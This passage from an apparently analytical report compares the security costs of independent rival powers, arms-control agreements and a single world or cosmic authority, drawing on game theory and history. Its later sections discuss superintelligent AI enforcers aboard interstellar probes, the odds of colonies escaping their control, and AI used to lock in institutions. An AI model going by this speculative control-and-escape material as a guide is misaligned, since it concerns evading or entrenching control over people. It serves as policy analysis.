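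Protection against natural hazards requires much less equipment than protection against an attack. A rock approaching a habitat at 30 kilometers a second takes more than two years to cover 15 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, while a relativistic projectile detected at that range would give only minutes of warning. A few telescopes near home might therefore be enough for rocks, and distant sentinels would add little. The protection is also worth no more than the damage it prevents. If a power would lose 0.01 percent of its output a year to rocks, it should count at most that much as a peacetime benefit, however much it spends on sensors.

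At technological maturity, research would bring no return because nothing useful would be left to discover, and manufacturers would have no better methods to learn. A mature power would therefore have no reason to pay for weapons research, so both the expense and its civilian benefits would disappear. Its security budget would consist of equipment and upkeep. That equipment would still have peacetime uses, since the civilization would still need to transmit energy and watch for asteroids.

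### From gross to net cost

If a power spends a share G of its output on security and a fraction u of that spending would have been worthwhile anyway, the net loss is

G × (1 − u)

If a power spends 3 percent of its output on security and a quarter of that spending is useful anyway, its net loss is 2.25 percent of output. The table uses invented figures to show one way this could happen.

| Equipment | Gross cost (share of output) | Useful anyway | Net cost (share of output) |
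|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 1% | half | 0.5% |
| Lasers | 1% | a quarter | 0.75% |
| Hidden forces and reserves | 1% | none | 1% |
| Total | 3% | a quarter | 2.25% |

The useful part of security spending is what a power would have been willing to pay for the equipment's peacetime service, which can be much less than the equipment cost. If a laser costs 100 and a power line that does the same peacetime job costs 25, only 25 counts as useful.

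The fraction u probably falls as security spending rises, because peacetime needs do not grow with the threat. If the power in the table had to spend 10 percent of its output on security and its peacetime needs stayed at 0.75 percent, its net loss would be 9.25 percent of output. If it had to spend only 0.5 percent, all on equipment it wanted anyway, it would lose nothing.

Peacetime uses could therefore make the most difference between galaxies, where sensors and lasers would probably take a thousandth of output or less. A power might want that much equipment even without rivals, but it would still lose any energy it gave up by moving away from its stars.

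## Can verified agreements replace defensive spending?

Verified agreements can replace much of what rivals spend on defense if each side can detect a breach and respond before the violator benefits. Each power would still need enough arms to survive until its response takes effect. Past treaties have saved money mainly by capping one type of expensive weapon that was easy to see.

### Making compliance pay

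An agreement lasts only if each party always does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived a condition for this, slightly rearranged here. Suppose a cheater gains G a year, compared with complying, until its rival detects the breach and reacts. Cooperation then ends for good, and the cheater loses L a year compared with complying. If the lag before the reaction is Δ years and the power discounts the future at a rate of r a year, compliance pays when

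G(1 − e^(−rΔ)) ≤ L·e^(−rΔ)

The left side is the gain before the reaction and the right side is the loss afterwards, each multiplied by r. Solving for the lag gives

Δ ≤ ln(1 + L/G) / r

For example, suppose two powers each produce 100 a year and an agreement has cut each one's arms spending from 10 to 2. A cheater would lose 8 a year if the agreement ended and gain 24 a year while its cheating went undetected. The table shows the totals at a discount rate of 5 percent.

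| Lag before the rival reacts | Gain before the reaction | Loss afterwards | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 23 | 152 | No |
| 5 years | 106 | 125 | No |
| 10 years | 189 | 97 | Yes |

Cheating becomes worthwhile when the lag reaches 5.8 years. If the powers discounted the future at only 1 percent, they could tolerate a lag of 29 years.

The lag includes the time a government takes to act on what it knows. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper critical of arms control, argues that the US government usually hesitates to call out violations and keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. In the example, a rival that detected a breach within a year but hesitated for five more years would react too late.

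The inequality also applies only if the victim can still react. In models where arms accumulate, the danger of a break-out is that the cheater wins outright and faces no punishment. Defense dominance gives the victim more time. If the victim holds 2 units of defense and each stops 10 units of attack, a cheater that adds 10 units of attack a year needs two years to match that defense. If each unit of defense stops 100 units of attack, the cheater needs twenty years.

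### When inspection exposes what it inspects

Rivals could shorten the lag by admitting inspectors, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security: inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to attack the country they inspect.

In their model, one state might secretly arm while another monitors it. Leaving out discounting within a single period, the first state complies if

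(λ + τ(1 − λ))·S ≥ λW − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds within the period, τ is the chance that monitors catch one that has not yet succeeded, and k is the program's cost. W is the value of success, and S is the surplus from the agreement, which the cheater stands to lose. Success also ends the agreement, because a newly armed state has good reason to reveal its weapons and demand concessions.

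With invented values of S = 20, W = 60 and k = 1, monitors need at least a 17 percent chance of catching a program that has a 10 percent chance of success. If the program's chance of success is 30 percent, they need at least a 79 percent chance of catching it. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore require much closer inspection.

But the monitoring state must also prefer keeping the agreement to using what its inspectors have learned to attack, which limits how much they can safely see. If catching cheats required opening 60 percent of a country's military sites, but opening more than 40 percent made an attack worthwhile, no level of inspection would work. Satellites could solve this problem if they cut the share of sites that inspectors needed to visit to 30 percent. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

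Their clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections, almost always at Saddam Hussein's palaces or at sites connected with his Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programs, but it also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

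Britain had a similar worry between the world wars, when the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Britain resisted the inspections that limits on armies and air forces would have required, and the great powers never agreed on such limits.

During the Cold War, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty succeeded with more limited inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

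Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The rivalries they studied were therefore large, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspection technology would have prevented. The Iraqi case is stronger evidence for the trade-off, because Iraq refused inspections that would have supported its claim to have disarmed.

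### Patience helps enforcement and hurts bargaining

Patient powers can enforce more agreements, but they may take longer to reach one. In Fearon's model of the negotiations, each side holds out for its preferred terms and bears the losses from having no agreement until one side gives in. The more a power cares about the future, the more it gains from better terms and the less it minds waiting.

In one of Fearon's examples, the better terms are worth 1 a year more than the worse ones, and each side loses 5 a year without an agreement. The average delay before agreement in the slowest equilibrium is then 1/(10r) years, where r is the annual discount rate. That is one year at a rate of 10 percent, ten years at 1 percent and a hundred years at 0.1 percent.

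By the same formula, the expected loss is one eleventh of the agreement's discounted value at every discount rate, so the longer delay need not waste a larger share of that value. Patient powers also place more value on the years after they agree. Delay could be shorter if the parties can split the difference, although Fearon notes that theory gives no clear answer when each is unsure how much the other would accept.

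Fearon offers the early Cold War as an example. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. On this reading, the United States stayed in the arms race because it expected better terms later. Coe and Vaynman emphasize the difficulty of inspection more than Fearon does.

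The two explanations are hard to separate. Governments rarely negotiate seriously over limits they cannot verify, so the record of negotiations makes disputes over terms look more important than they are. Fearon recognizes this bias and presents the historical evidence as preliminary.

### Why settled borders stay fortified

Even fully informed states that reach a fair settlement may need fortifications to make their promises believable. Grossman (2004), in *Peace and War in Territorial Disputes*, considers two states that divide a territory worth V and promise not to attack. If one breaks its promise, the other can mobilize a counterattack.

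Suppose the whole territory is worth V, and a dollar spent on counterattack is as effective as q dollars spent on attack. After paying for the war, the attacker can expect V/(1 + q)². A state that already holds half the territory has no reason to attack if this is no more than V/2, so q must be at least √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If counterattacks are that effective, the border can stay unfortified.

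When fortifications are less effective, each state must spend about 0.086V/f on them, where V is the territory's value and f is the strength of a dollar of fortification relative to a dollar of attack. If f = 1, the two states together spend 17 percent of the territory's value, compared with 50 percent if they fight over it. If f is below 0.34, the fortifications would cost more than the war. Grossman assumes that attackers have the advantage, but if the formula also holds when defenders have a hundred-to-one advantage (f = 100), the two states together would spend 0.17 percent of the territory's value.

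For a fortified peace to work, the fortifications must also last more than about eight years before they need rebuilding, assuming f = 1 and states value next year at 90 percent of this year. Borders are easier to leave open when victory is temporary. If the loser could rearm and fight again within about four years, neither state would attack, even if counterattacks were useless, because the gain would be too brief to justify giving up future peaceful settlements.

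Better inspection would not remove the need to spend on fortifications, because the states in Grossman's model already know each other's capabilities. An agreement can still save these states the amount by which war costs more than fortifications.

### Two treaties and what they saved

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were straining their budgets in a race to build battleships. The 1922 Washington treaty allowed Britain and the United States 500,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 300,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (Somogyi and Blanton, *The Washington Naval Treaty*, 2022). The treaty needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build in open dockyards, where spies could easily spot them.

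Britain scrapped 20 large warships and canceled four new ones. According to Hansard (1926), the record of British parliamentary debates, canceling the four saved about £28 million of the roughly £30 million they would have cost to build. Keeping them in service would have cost roughly another £2 million a year. The scrapped ships had each cost at most about £100,000 a year, so most of the saving came from the canceled ships.

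Winding down an arms race also costs money. A cable from Tokyo, *Fourteen Big Ships Scrapped*, reported that Japan's draft naval estimates cut construction and maintenance by about £14 million. The net reduction was only about £7 million because the estimates included £6 million for scrapping and construction under the treaty.

The treaty also shows how hard rivals bargain over terms. Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of American strength, which both navies thought would be enough for Japan to win in its home waters, but the Americans insisted on 60. As Nakatani (2021) explains in *Washington Conference 1921-1922*, Japan accepted the lower figure in return for a ban on new fortifications on the three powers' Pacific islands. A fortified island could serve as a base for attack as well as protect its garrison.

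Navies shifted some of their effort to ships that the treaty did not limit tightly. They converted unfinished battle cruisers into aircraft carriers, and the signatories had to meet again to discuss cruisers, destroyers and submarines. A 1930 treaty extended the limits, but Japan announced in 1934 that it would not renew them. The system therefore restrained spending on battleships for little more than a decade.

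In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to forgo most missile defenses. The treaty allowed each country two defense sites, one near its capital and one near missile silos, according to the U.S. Army. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one each. Both relied on satellites to check compliance, which avoided the Soviet objection to inspectors on the ground.

According to the Brookings Institution, the American system, Safeguard, was expected to cost $10.3 billion in total, and the government had spent nearly $6 billion by the time its one site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in 1975. The remaining $4.3 billion or so is an upper limit on the savings on Safeguard itself, because the program was already in political trouble. The Senate had approved its first phase only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. A separate Brookings list attributes the cancellation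 to high operating costs and limited defensive benefits.

The treaty's effect is clearer in Montana, where it led the Defense Department to cancel a second site and then spend more than $600,000 restoring the land, according to a history from Malmstrom Air Force Base (2025). The treaty may have saved more by giving each side less reason to buy missiles to overwhelm the other's missile defenses, but nobody can observe what each would have bought without it.

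Saving money was only one aim of the 1972 treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage together when it negotiated the treaty. Governments that sign agreements to gain an advantage may spend the savings on competing in other areas.

### The price of inspectors

Inspectors' salaries and equipment cost far less than weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into bombs, has a regular budget of roughly 400 million euros a year, and inspections take less than half of it. The nine nuclear-armed states spend about 100 billion dollars a year on nuclear weapons, more than 200 times the agency's whole budget.

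This comparison makes verified disarmament look cheaper than it would be. The agency works mainly in countries without nuclear weapons, and it does not count warheads in countries that have them. Counting warheads might require access to weapons plants and military bases. The budget also excludes national spy satellites and the forces that states would keep in case an agreement failed.

Coe and Vaynman's model treats inspection as free because its budget is usually negligible compared with the costs of arming and war. The larger expense may be the extra defense a power needs because inspection exposes its forces to rivals. If inspection made attacks 20 percent more effective, a power that had been safe with 2 units of defense would need 2.4.

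### Shared defenses and readable commitments

Allies can save on defense without any authority above them. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser treated an alliance's deterrent as a public good, because once it protects one member, it protects the others. Each ally weighs only its own benefit when deciding how much to spend, so the alliance spends less than its members would jointly want, and large members bear a disproportionate share of the cost.

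Suppose a large power would buy 60 units of deterrence on its own and a small one would buy 20. If they ally and every unit protects both, the large power still buys 60 and the small one buys none, so together they buy 60 units instead of 80. Both would gain from agreeing to buy more, but if a rival alliance would match any increase, their failure to agree saves resources for everyone.

A more speculative approach would let powers inspect one another's decisions before anyone acts. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. In a one-time arms decision, each power could submit a program that disarms if the other program is identical to it and arms otherwise. If both do, both disarm. A power that submits anything else faces an armed rival, so neither gains by switching.

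Using programs that read each other removes the detection lag, because each program responds to the other's rule instead of waiting for a breach. But the powers must know that the programs they read are the ones that will control their weapons. Checking this requires inspection too, and a program that reveals how a power would fight or bargain could expose as much as a tour of its bases. Requiring identical programs is also fragile, since a harmless difference in wording would make both sides arm.

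### Agreements across light years

If a power breaks an agreement with a rival D light years away, the rival cannot see the breach for at least D years, and any retaliation it sends takes at least another D years to arrive. The lag in Fearon's inequality is therefore at least 2D years when the punishment has to travel from the rival.

The table keeps the earlier values of 24 a year for cheating and 8 a year for losing the agreement. It assumes that the breach is visible from the start.

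| Distance between powers | Shortest lag | Highest yearly discount rate at which compliance pays |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light years | 8.4 years | 3.4% |
| 1,000 light years | 2,000 years | 0.014% |
| 100,000 light years | 200,000 years | 0.00014% |
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 0.000006% |

A power's discount rate includes the chance that something will make the agreement irrelevant. Even if powers in the Milky Way and Andromeda valued all future years equally, the threat of punishment would deter cheating only if that chance stayed below about one in 17 million a year.

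Distance does less harm to an agreement that relies on rearming in time, because a cheater's weapons have to cross the same distance as the light that reveals them. If a power builds beam weapons for 1,000 years before firing, its rival can see the build-up begin 1,000 years before the beam arrives, however far apart they are. Slower weapons give more warning. Two galaxies could therefore keep few defenses if each could rebuild faster than the other could arm, but the plan would fail if either could hide its build-up.

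On-site inspectors could find preparations that telescopes miss, but their reports would travel no faster than light. At 4.2 light years, detecting a breach after one year instead of twenty would cut the lag from 28.4 years to 9.4 and raise the highest workable discount rate from 1 percent to 3.1 percent. Between the two galaxies, detecting a breach 1,000 years sooner would shorten the lag by only 0.02 percent.

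Distance also makes the inspectors' knowledge less dangerous, because habitats can move before an attacker uses it. Suppose an attacker in Andromeda aimed beams using inspectors' records of ten billion habitats in the Milky Way, and each habitat had since changed its speed by 30 meters a second. The areas the attacker would have to search for them would add up to the area of the galaxy's whole disk. If the attacker were only 4.2 light years away, the same change in speed would move a habitat by only about 8 million kilometers, and the records would still help the attacker aim.

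Inspectors would change the inequality much more if they could respond on the spot. If they could disable the forbidden weapons or impose an equivalent loss within a year, the lag would be one year at any distance, and compliance would be worthwhile at discount rates up to 29 percent. But the host would have to accept a rival's armed garrison, which would do some of the work of a central enforcer. The garrison would also have to stay loyal for millions of years to a government whose orders took 2.5 million years to arrive.

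## What would a single world or cosmic authority spend on staying in control?

A single authority could probably pay for its police, courts and armed reserve with a few percent of output, since many of today's governments keep order for less than that. It could lose far more by taxing for its own benefit, or by forbidding settlement that might create rivals. A complete ban on settling other stars would give up nearly all the resources within reach.

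### What control requires

A single authority has no outside rival to arm against, but it must stop rivals from forming within. It spends resources on monitoring, policing, a reserve of force, and checks on its own agents. It also loses the useful activity it forbids because challengers might grow out of it. Independent powers also police their own people, so only spending beyond what they would have spent on this counts as a cost of uniting them.

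Defense dominance makes the reserve of force less useful, because a province that breaks away gains the same defensive advantage that protects independent powers. Suppose a province produces 1 percent of all output and spends a tenth of that on fortifications. If each unit of defense offsets 100 units of attack, the center must spend 10 percent of all output to match it. If each unit offsets 1,000, the center would need more than the rest of the realm produces. The center would do better to stop provinces from fortifying, which means spending less on armies and more on inspectors and local garrisons.

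### Police, prisons and private guards

Where outside threats are mild, internal security already costs as much as defense or more. European Union governments spent 1.8 percent of output on public order and safety in 2015 and 1.4 percent on defense, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Hungary spends above EU average on public order, safety*. Spending on public order ranged from 1.0 percent in Denmark and Luxembourg to 2.8 percent in Bulgaria. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counts police, fire services, courts and prisons as public order and safety. Defense and public order together took 3 percent of EU output in 2022, according to *Public spending on defence, public order and safety in Spain* (2024).

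Andorra, which has no army and relies on France and Spain for its defense, is closer to a realm without rivals. alto.ad's *Andorra Boosts Public Order Spending to 72.5M Euros in 2025* (2026) puts public order spending at 1.8 percent of output. Police receive 39.3 million euros, courts 17 million, fire services 10 million and prisons 5.5 million. Without the fire services, the share is a little under 1.6 percent. But Andorra's police have no rebellious provinces to control, so this is closer to the cost of ordinary law and order than to that of staying in power.

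Government budgets also leave out private guards. The United States has more private security guards than high school teachers, according to The Society Pages. Most guards and police officers protect people and property from crime, and the world would need them whether it had one government or two hundred.

### How much work goes into guarding

Economists use a broader measure, guard labor, for work that enforces rules and claims instead of producing goods. In *Guard Labor* (2004), Bowles and Jayadev counted supervisors, police, private guards, court and prison staff, soldiers and arms makers. They also included prisoners and the unemployed, because the threat of jail or job loss helps make everyone else follow the rules.

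By this count, guard labor rose from 6 percent of the American labor force in 1890 to 26 percent in 2002. Supervisors made up 15.7 percent of the labor force that year, the military 1.5 percent, and police, prison staff and private guards about 2 percent. *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States* (Petach and Wilson 2024) uses an occupation-based definition and finds a rise from 19.5 percent in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017.

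The total greatly overstates what a government spends on control. It includes supervisors, who also solve technical problems, as Bowles and Jayadev acknowledge. A warehouse foreman does little to keep a government in office, and independent powers would employ foremen too.

Differences between countries are more informative. Bowles and Jayadev lacked comparable data on police and private guards, but even without them, guard labor ranged from a tenth of the labor force in Switzerland to more than a fifth in Britain and the United States. Supervisors were 4.4 percent of employees in Sweden and about three times that in the United States. Among eight rich countries, those with more income inequality tended to have more guard labor, with a correlation of 0.91.

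Bowles and Jayadev suggest that inequalities people regard as illegitimate are expensive to maintain. If so, an authority that most people accepted would need far fewer guards than one that had conquered them. They warn that their figures do not establish causes. Some societies may also rely more on informal pressure, which their figures miss. For example, a Swiss household might complain directly to a noisy neighbor, while an American household would call the police.

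### Who guards the guards?

An authority's own officials and soldiers are well placed to overthrow it, so it has to watch them too. The watchers also need watching, but each layer is smaller than the one it watches, so the total is limited. If one watcher can follow ten people, 1,000 people need 100 watchers, those 100 need ten, and those ten need one. That makes 111 watchers, or about 11 percent of the original 1,000 people. If one watcher could follow 1,000 people, the figure would be about 0.1 percent.

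The authority can also pay its guards to stay loyal. Suppose a guard could gain 100 by helping a plot and would lose the job if caught. If the chance of getting caught is 50 percent, the guard will stay loyal as long as the job is worth at least 200 more than the next best one. If the chance is only 10 percent, the job must be worth 1,000 more.

Bowles and Jayadev point out that loyalty pay only moves wealth from one person to another, while monitoring uses up labor that could have produced something. Employers ignore this difference because both come out of their profits, so they monitor too much and pay too little. An authority that wanted to save resources would rely more on loyalty pay. It would still need some monitoring, because loyalty pay doesn't deter people who are certain to escape detection.

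### Rulers who tax for themselves

This section has so far assumed that the authority wants only to keep order, but a ruler with a monopoly of force might also use it to get rich. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996), the economists Martin McGuire and Mancur Olson argued that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in the economy, because taxes bring in more when subjects produce more. They concluded that such a ruler would leave people enough reason to work, rather than take everything as a passing bandit would.

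A small example shows how much waste remains. Suppose an economy would produce 100 without taxes, and output falls by 1 for each percentage point of tax. A ruler who collects a share t of output receives

100·t(1 − t)

The ruler's revenue is highest at a tax rate of 50 percent. Output is then 50 out of a possible 100, and the ruler and the subjects get 25 each. The lost output equals what two equal rivals lose to arms when they fight over everything they produce. The loss of well-being is smaller, because people who work less have more leisure.

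Such a ruler also builds too little. At a tax rate of 50 percent, a road that costs 10 must raise output by at least 20 before it pays for itself in taxes, so the ruler rejects many roads that would benefit the economy as a whole.

McGuire and Olson found that rulers take less when they earn part of their income in the same economy. If the ruling group earns a share F of all private income, its best tax rate in this example is (1 − 2F)/(2 − 2F).

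| Rulers' share of private income | Tax rate they choose | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 |
| 25% | 33% | 67 |
| 50% or more | 0% | 100 |

A singleton that represented most of its subjects would therefore waste little in this way, even if it cared only about its own supporters. The argument also holds only if the ruler expects to stay in power. A ruler who might lose power next year gains more by seizing wealth now than by letting it grow.

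Boaz Moselle and Benjamin Polak were less optimistic in *A Model of a Predatory State* (2001), which compares a profit-seeking ruler with anarchy and with organized bandits. They showed that a ruler can raise output and still leave the population poorer, and that in some cases output also falls. For example, suppose bandits hold output to 80 and steal 30, leaving producers with 50. A ruler who suppresses the bandits might raise output to 90 but collect 45 in taxes, leaving producers with 45, which is 5 less than they kept under the bandits.

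Competition between rulers may leave people worse off than having no state at all. In *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (2012), Kai Konrad and Stergios Skaperdas considered people who can guard themselves, form self-governing groups or submit to lords who sell protection for profit. The lords compete by fighting over subjects instead of lowering prices as ordinary sellers do, and the warriors they hire can use up everything that shared protection saves. Self-government serves the population best, but Konrad and Skaperdas found that it has trouble surviving alongside the lords.

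A singleton would end the fighting between lords, but the top position would still be worth competing for. In the tax example it is worth 25 a year. If ten factions within the singleton could compete for it every year on equal terms, as in Tullock's contest with decisiveness of 1, they would together spend 22.5 a year. Secure rules of succession would avoid most of that spending, and so would a low tax rate, since there would be less to win.

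### What unification did in China and Japan

In a few historical cases, one authority replaced many. Bressler and colleagues describe how better military organization and siege methods allowed the state of Qin to conquer the rest of China in nine years, ending more than two centuries of war in 221 BC. Japan's warlords fought for over a century before three successive leaders united the country, and the Edo period that followed, from 1600 to 1868, was peaceful and prosperous. Bressler and colleagues add that China was generally most prosperous under a single dynasty, although conquering it killed a great many people. Federation would have saved the same resources without the war.

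An army can remain expensive after it has defeated every rival. When Toyotomi Hideyoshi completed his conquest of Japan in 1590, he had at least 250,000 experienced soldiers and no enemies left at home. Disbanding the army was especially hard because he had won over many lords by promising them riches from future conquests. In 1592 he sent it to Korea instead, starting a six-year war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. A world authority created by force could face the same problem, while one created by agreement would have made fewer promises to soldiers.

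In Edo-period Japan, the Tokugawa shoguns avoided major wars for more than two centuries, but partly by making potential rivals waste money and by closing off opportunities. They made regional lords spend alternate years in the capital and keep their families there as hostages. Many lords spent a large part of their income on the journeys and on second households. From the 1630s the government also barred its subjects from traveling abroad.

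Qin and Edo Japan show that unification can end a war, but not whether unified regions do better over the long run. In *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng argued that China united because it faced one severe threat, from the steppe to its north, while Europe faced smaller threats from several sides and stayed divided. The united empire taxed its people more lightly, and its population grew faster in peacetime. But when its defenses failed, the damage spread further and its population fell more sharply.

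Occasional disasters can cancel the gain from lower taxes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a united region's population grows by 0.4 percent a year but falls by 35 percent once a century, while a divided region's grows by 0.2 percent a year and falls by 15 percent once a century. Over each century, the united region's population shrinks by 3 percent and the divided region's grows by 4 percent.

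Ko and colleagues' comparison supports the claim that one authority can need less tax money for defense than many, although low taxes may also reflect weak control over distant tax collectors. Population growth is an incomplete measure of success, because rivalry among European states may also have encouraged invention. That benefit would disappear at technological maturity, but the danger of a single point of failure would remain.

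### Forbidding settlement

In space, a singleton's largest loss could be the resources it chooses not to use. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects a strong world government to emerge over the coming centuries and regulate economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Independent colonies could undo this regulation by multiplying without limit, adopting other values and outcompeting industries at home. They would also lower the status of whoever ran the central government.

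The government could try to control its colonies, but distant colonists would slow everything down if they had to wait years for permission or took part in central decisions. A single colony that escaped and kept expanding could also undo the success of controlling all the others. Hanson concludes that the government may ban settlement beyond some manageable distance. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, he considers such a ban the most important obstacle to spreading through space, and calls expansion under permanent central control "crazy hard".

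An authority that limited its expansion to stay in control would give up almost all the resources it could reach. Well over 10,000 stars lie within 100 light years of the Sun, fewer than one in five million of the galaxy's stars. A government that stayed at home would use one star out of roughly 10^22 in the reachable universe. If rival powers used up 99 percent of the reachable resources in a race to settle space, they would still have the equivalent of 10^20 stars.

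Hanson's forecast depends on a long chain of political guesses. A ban on expansion would also leave the home civilization weak if it ever met aliens who had expanded, but he thinks governments with more immediate concerns may give little weight to a danger perhaps a billion years away.

A government could also ban independent settlers and still use other star systems. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, by Jordan Stone, suggests sending machines to harvest energy or carry out some other fixed purpose, which would leave no independent population to rebel. Machines might supply nearly everything the government wanted if it valued only energy and computation, but the ban would still rule out most of what it hoped for if it wanted many self-governing societies.

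### What it would take to govern a galaxy

The alternative to a ban is an authority that travels with the settlers. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, set out how much such an authority would have to do if it had to prevent disasters capable of destroying a whole galaxy:

- spread ahead of civilization, or along with it
- be impossible to overthrow, manipulate or avoid
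- know every route to such a disaster or to astronomical suffering
- observe all activity that could lead there
- have the power to stop anyone who tried
- find emerging alien civilizations and absorb or cooperate with them

Stone remarks that the required knowledge and power basically describe God. An authority that only wanted to save on arms would need much less of both. It would have to detect fortresses, fleets and unauthorized launches, but it would not need to understand every dangerous physics experiment. It could also tolerate occasional failures if a rebel could not conquer its neighbors, because the rest of the realm would need only enough defenses to contain the rebel.

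In a later essay, Stone considers limiting how much any one owner may hold, with an enforcer that holds more than anyone else. The reserve the enforcer needs depends on how many owners might join forces. If there are 1,000 equal owners, it can match any one of them with 0.1 percent of all resources, an alliance of ten with 1 percent, and an alliance of 100 with 9 percent. This assumes attack and defense are evenly balanced, so the enforcer would need more if owners could fortify.

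Stone suggests using the reserve for agreed moral purposes when the enforcer does not need it. The enforcer would then lose only what it had to keep ready for combat, plus whatever it lost by choosing equipment that suited both jobs. Stone also considers building oversight into every civilization's infrastructure to alert the others to trouble. That would require less central force, but the others would have to be willing to act.

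Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting a superintelligent AI enforcer on every craft that leaves the solar system. Each enforcer would remain stronger than anyone in its colony and would let no probe leave without a copy of itself aboard. It would protect property and prevent catastrophes and extreme suffering, and it could also enforce limits on wasteful racing. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

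Local enforcers avoid the delay of sending orders or troops across light years. They would also arrive before anyone could fortify, so they would have the defender's advantage. Carrying them should take little extra energy. Even a one-ton enforcer would add only 2 percent to the launch energy of a 50-ton probe.

Surveillance would take more resources. Forethought expects that an enforcer might have to monitor every large industrial facility in its star system and check how people used their computers, but does not estimate how much this would take. If the enforcer used 1 percent of each system's output, that share would be the same at any distance from home, because each system would supply the resources for its own surveillance.

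The enforcers would have to be extremely reliable. If each colony had a one-in-a-million chance per century of escaping control, a single colony would have a 1 percent chance of escaping over a million years, but among 1,000 colonies about ten would escape. Keeping the chance of even one escape near 1 percent would require cutting each colony's risk by a factor of 1,000. If each additional layer of checks stopped nine out of ten escapes that got past the others, three more layers would be enough. If each layer used 0.1 percent of output, the three would use 0.3 percent.

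This arithmetic works only if the layers fail independently, and identical enforcers could all share the same flaw. Forethought notes that different designs would reduce this danger but raise the chance that at least one was faulty.

Forethought would also delay settlement until people had chosen the enforcers' rules carefully, perhaps until technology was nearly mature. Waiting would sacrifice few resources if nobody else claimed them first. A signal sent today could eventually reach places that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year. Waiting 1,000 years would therefore lose about 0.00002 percent of the reachable volume, and waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 percent.

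Enforcement need not last forever either. Forethought suggests that enforcers could switch themselves off once settlers had claimed every reachable star and cosmic expansion had separated the galaxies. But that would end any protection against suffering inside a colony, and rivalry could return among neighbors still within reach of each other.

### Could machines make control cheap?

The main evidence that staying in control could take few resources comes from arguments about what advanced AI would make possible. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI able to do all the work people do could keep an institution stable for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Like Assadi, they rely on error correction and on agents that need not die. AI systems that shared the institution's aims could replace the officials and soldiers whose loyalty rulers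 now have to buy or monitor, and the institution would also avoid succession struggles.

These savings apply to the expensive parts of human government. One tested design could fill billions of posts, and a central power would no longer need to train and persuade each new generation of guards.

Bowles and Jayadev describe a small precedent from American trucking. In the 1980s, companies installed trip recorders that logged each truck's speed and idle time. Drivers slowed down, and drivers who owned their trucks lost business to company fleets. These owners had an advantage because they had good reason to take care of their own trucks, but cheap monitoring removed much of that advantage. Cheaper surveillance might likewise let one authority manage what only independent powers could manage before.

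But trip recorders worked because drivers could not easily tamper with them and had little to gain by trying. A colony that wanted independence would have far more reason to subvert its enforcer, and possibly millions of years to look for a way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also assume that people can build AI systems that reliably keep the aims they are given. Forethought would support the plan only with strong guarantees that the enforcers would apply only a narrow set of rules, and would probably oppose it otherwise.

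## Do security costs favour coordination or a singleton once catastrophe is set aside?

Security costs favour a singleton if they take a large share of independent powers' resources. If they take only a few percent, a slight difference in how well each arrangement uses its resources can outweigh them. Agreements or a federation might also save most of the same resources with less central power.

### The break-even comparison

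Let w be the share of resources that independent powers lose to security costs. Let c be the share a singleton spends on staying in control, and t the cost of creating it as a share of all the resources it will ever have. Each order then gets some value, q, from every unit of resources it has left. The singleton is better if

(1 − c − t) × q(singleton) > (1 − w) × q(plural)

With w = 3 percent, c = 1 percent and t = 0, the singleton has 99 units to use and the independent powers have 97, so the singleton does worse if it uses each unit more than about 2 percent less well than they do. With w = 50 percent and c = 5 percent, it does better even if it uses each unit only 53 percent as well.

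The table shows how well a singleton has to use each unit, compared with independent powers, to break even when t = 0.

| Lost to security costs (w) | Singleton spends 1% on control | Singleton spends 5% on control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 101% | 105% |
| 3% | 98% | 102% |
| 10% | 91% | 95% |
| 50% | 51% | 53% |

The top row is close to the estimate for sensors and lasers between galaxies. The bottom row is close to the simplest models of conflict, in which rivals can seize everything. Only costs that a singleton would avoid belong in w. If a singleton and coordinating powers would both spend 0.5 percent on telescopes to watch for asteroids, that spending cancels out.

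The cost of creating a singleton matters less the longer it lasts. If unification took five years' output and then saved 2 percent of output a year, the savings would cover the cost in 250 years, and over a million years the cost would be only 0.0005 percent of total output. Failed attempts would add to the cost. If each attempt took five years' output and only one in ten succeeded, the savings would take 2,500 years on average to cover the total.

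### Bostrom's case for efficiency

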